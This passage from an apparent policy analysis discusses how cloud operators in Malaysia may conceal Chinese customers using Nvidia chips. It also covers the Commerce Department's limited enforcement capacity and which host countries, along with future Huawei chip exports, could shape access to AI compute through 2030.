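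Operators can also hide who the customer is. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of the cloud company Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba. The building's owner may see only the company that rents the space. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, which still leaves the market open to them.

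BIS would struggle to police all this alone. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and think even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. They also note that Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens to their chips after a distributor resells them, unless they knew the distributor intended to divert them. The coalition's limits would therefore depend on the hosts' cooperation.

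The Southeast Asian hosts matter most in this scenario today, because they already have the data centers and the Chinese customers. The Gulf could overtake them by 2030 if it builds what it has planned. It matters more here than in the first scenario because it could play Washington and Beijing against each other. India is a less likely host, because it has blocked hundreds of Chinese apps, including TikTok, since the 2020 border clash and would not want to help China's armed forces. Russia has little computing power to rent out and would mainly compete with Chinese labs for scarce chips.

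The suppliers would have less leverage over all these host countries if Huawei began exporting chips in large numbers. A country could then fill a data centre with Chinese chips and lease it to Chinese labs without depending on Washington for the hardware. Huawei doesn't plan exports on that scale yet, so the suppliers probably have until around 2030 to offer the hosts something better.
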